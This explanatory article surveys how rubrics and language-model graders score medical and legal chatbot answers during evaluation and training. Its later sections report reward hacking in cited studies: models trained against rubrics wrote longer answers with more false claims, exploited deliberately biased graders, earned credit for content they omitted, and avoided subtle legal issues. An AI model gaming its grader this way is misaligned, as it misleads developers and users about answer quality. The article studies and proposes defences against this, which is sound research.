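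OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports a comparison that didn't rely on case-specific rubrics. A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above other physicians' answers on every quality they judged, including accuracy. So the models' advantage doesn't come only from meeting the criteria in a rubric. But none of these published scores separately measures how models handle popular misconceptions.

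### What OpenAI says the rubrics are for

By June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI. The company says it turns their feedback into rubrics, which its researchers use to measure whether answers are accurate, safe, clear and suitably cautious.

OpenAI says that physicians' feedback informs how ChatGPT responds and helps improve it over time, but it does not say that rubric scores serve as rewards in training. A company can use rubrics without rewarding a model for meeting them, for example to choose which version to release or to find topics where it needs better training data. The physicians would then influence the model less directly, and the model would have less opportunity to learn how to exploit the grader.

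OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers that its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It credits its progress in health to both more capable models and the physicians' work, so this figure doesn't isolate the rubrics' contribution.

### Rubrics that models write

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They started with about 20,000 medical questions that already had reference answers. GPT-4o wrote a rubric from each reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric to produce the reward.

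They tried adding up the points for each criterion, and also asking the grader for a single mark out of ten based on the whole rubric, which worked slightly better. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on marks given without a rubric or a reference answer. The advantage was much smaller when the grader without a rubric could see the reference answer.

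A separate experiment compared these rubrics with physicians' rubrics. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
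| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The difference between the last two scores is too small to mean much. A good reference answer seems able to convey a specialist's knowledge about as well as a rubric the specialist writes, but this only helps if the reference answer is right. Gunjal and colleagues write that their reference answers came from experts or from stronger language models, and they don't describe any specialist checking the 20,000 medical rubrics.

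Specialists may also be better at predicting mistakes. When the researchers removed the pitfalls from the model-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models struggle to write useful pitfalls because doing so requires intuition and expertise about likely errors. For example, a doctor whose patients have taken old pills will think to add a penalty for recommending leftover antibiotics, but a model is unlikely to add one when its reference answer recommends rest and fluids. Lay people may also miss it, since the lay users who wrote criteria for diet advice included none about safety.

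A model can also copy a mistake from the user's question into the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues made a similar set of rubrics for science, and the question in one of their published examples is how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". The reference answer doesn't mention it, but the rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A model that only pointed out the error would risk losing those points.

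The same could happen if a woman in Leeds asked what share of her boyfriend's house she gets as his common-law wife. A model might write a rubric that awards points for explaining that share. Training would then teach the chatbot to answer as if her premise were true, even though no human rater had endorsed it. Gunjal and colleagues didn't measure how often such mistakes get into rubrics. They are probably rare in rubrics about colds, because current models are reliable on the facts about antibiotics.

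A mistake in a rubric can do more harm than a mistaken label. When lay raters label answers, those who know a myth is false reduce its reward advantage over the correct answer. Only a few people write a rubric, and the grader applies their criteria to every answer, so no other raters' judgments offset a wrong criterion, even when specialists wrote it. A second specialist therefore needs to check the rubric.

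### Rubrics for law

Lawyers checked one another's criteria for PRBench, a test of legal and financial questions (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). The legal part has 500 tasks and 9,092 criteria, all written by people with law degrees. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not. Across law and finance, the experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria.

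This suggests that few of the criteria are wrong. It doesn't show that two lawyers would have written the same rubric, because approving a colleague's criterion is much easier than thinking of it independently. It also doesn't show that the rubrics are complete.

In nearly half of the legal tasks, the user is not an expert. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the question writers to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, which would be essential for a question about common-law marriage.

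In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar for Chinese law. Their test has 649 questions, most based on real users' requests for legal advice, and 12,337 criteria. Three legal experts worked on each question. The reference answers and rubrics for the initial 872 questions cost about $154,000, or roughly $177 per question. At that price, rubrics for the 20,000 medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* would have cost about $3.6 million, which explains the appeal of having a model write them.

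One of the quality checks in *LexRubric* could remove questions about popular myths. The researchers had three models of different sizes answer each question, assuming a larger model should do better, and dropped the question if its rubric couldn't separate the answers even after revision. But a rubric may fail to separate the answers because all three models repeat the same myth, and such a question is worth keeping.

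In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) graded models' legal reasoning against court judgments. A language model built their dataset, LEGIT, by extracting the issues and the court's conclusions from 24,406 Korean judgments. Given the facts of a case, another model has to predict the outcome and explain its reasoning. It earns up to five points for the correct final order, two for finding the issues the court discussed, and three for reaching the same conclusions on them.

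Two groups of lawyers used these rubrics to mark answers to 44 of the problems. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87. This is very high, perhaps partly because the rubrics include the court's decision.

Court judgments are a good source of correct law, but they mostly cover points that somebody thought worth arguing. A lawyer who knows that common-law marriage doesn't exist in English law is unlikely to base a claim on it, so a rubric drawn from English judgments might never mention the myth.

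Lee and colleagues also used the LEGIT score as a reward for a small model. After training, the model got more final orders and issues right but identified fewer of the issues. The researchers think it learned to avoid subtle issues it might get wrong. A model trained this way might correctly tell the woman in Leeds that she isn't married but leave out the narrower claim to the house that she does have.

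### How well LLM graders match specialists

A good rubric still needs a grader that applies it as a specialist would, and early results with language models were discouraging. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to questions in their fields. Language models chose the same answer as the dietitians 68% of the time and as the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

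These models are now old, and they had to choose the better answer overall without a rubric. GPT-4o agreed with the two psychotherapists in the previous section more often, though on easier pairs. Recent legal studies tested graders with rubrics.

| Grader | What it judged | Agreement with specialists | Specialists' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Akyürek and colleagues) | Whether an answer met a legal or financial criterion | 0.605 | 0.589 |
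| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Akyürek and colleagues) | The same | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Chen and colleagues) | Whether an answer met a legal criterion | 79.4%, or 0.589 | Not reported |
| GPT and Gemini models (Lee and colleagues) | Whether an answer covered and correctly decided legal issues | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.87 |

The decimals are corrected for chance and can be compared only within a row. On PRBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts did with one another. On LEGIT, the graders were still clearly worse than lawyers.

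The type of mistake a grader makes also matters. Lee and colleagues compared one of their graders with the lawyers in detail and found it too lenient, because it accepted legal concepts that resembled the right one. Such a grader might not distinguish an unmarried partner's claim under property law from a wife's claim to a share of the house. The common-law marriage myth comes from confusing the two.

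### What nobody thought to write

Even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly can reward bad answers, because a rubric only covers what its writers thought of. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics that models had written. The grader, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria.

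The panel then compared the model's answers before and after training. Using the rubrics, its members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the criteria may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the points, while those that check whether the answer is true or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A model can therefore score higher by writing longer answers. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is a correlation from a single training run, and models rather than doctors judged the answers,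 but the explanation is plausible.

The physician-written rubrics in HealthBench are better balanced, with 22.5% of the points on criteria that guard against errors. But physicians can't foresee every error. Under the doctor's rubric for colds, a chatbot could earn three points for recommending paracetamol and lose nothing for giving a dangerous dose. The doctor could add a penalty for any false medical statement, but then the grader would need medical knowledge, and its misconceptions could affect the score.

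Attitudes are even harder for a rubric to cover. For the landlord's question about a tenant with schizophrenia, a psychiatrist might award points for saying that most people with the diagnosis are not violent, and deduct points for advice to warn the other tenants. An answer could earn those points and still suggest asking for extra references, a larger deposit or a shorter lease. The rubric would need a separate criterion for each suggestion. A broader criterion, such as "treats the applicant like any other", would cover them all but leave more to the grader's judgement.

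### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the model rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, all three panel members judged 39% unmet early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

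After a while, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of what it had gained on HealthBench. Its reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

The graders made three kinds of mistake, in fairly similar numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when it was at most implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. On the rubric for colds, a model might learn to write "see a doctor if you are worried" and get five points for warning signs without naming any. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in much the same proportions.

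In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a grader by adding 0.5 to the normal score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. They tested each bias on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, and a small model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases.

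Before training, this model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the unbiased grader raised its score to 47.4. The model reached 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, but a bonus for self-praise lowered its score to 36.1, below where it had started.

The model tended to learn a bias sooner if the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues tested only biases about style, but their finding suggests that a model could learn biased attitudes in the same way. For example, if a grader slightly favours wary advice about psychiatric patients, a model might learn this bias early because caution is common in good medical answers. Its advice might then become warier than any psychiatrist intended.

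A better grader helps, and so does stopping training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

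### Credit for things an answer leaves out

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) examine what happens when a grader gives credit for content that isn't in the answer. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still gives it credit.

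To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited with meeting a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted whatever the criterion required and left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits. Because a model made the deletions, some may have been incomplete, but the grades evidently depended little on whether the required content was there.

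One such mistake can reverse what the model learns. The friendly answer that recommends leftover antibiotics and never mentions viruses should score −1/16. If the grader wrongly gives it the eight points for saying that antibiotics don't act on viruses, it scores 7/16. Suppose the model's other three answers to the question score 11/16, 3/16 and 3/16. The average is then 6/16, so training makes the friendly answer more likely because it scored above average. With correct grading, the average would be 4/16 and training would make the friendly answer less likely. Fan and Yoon found that such reversals can occur in recorded training data.

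To fix this, they have the grader give three marks for each criterion, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. The answer gets credit only for the lowest mark. They also rewrite vague criteria during training, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

This raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary rubric training. The gain on the hardest part of HealthBench was about 3 points. Some of the improvement may come from another change, an extra reward for answers that let a second model work out the key facts.

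If the grader checks that the content is present, an answer that never mentions viruses should not earn those eight points. Evidence is harder to mark, because the grader may have to rely on its own knowledge when the question comes with no source. A grader that treated common-law marriage as legally valid could give full marks for evidence to an answer telling the woman in Leeds that she is married.
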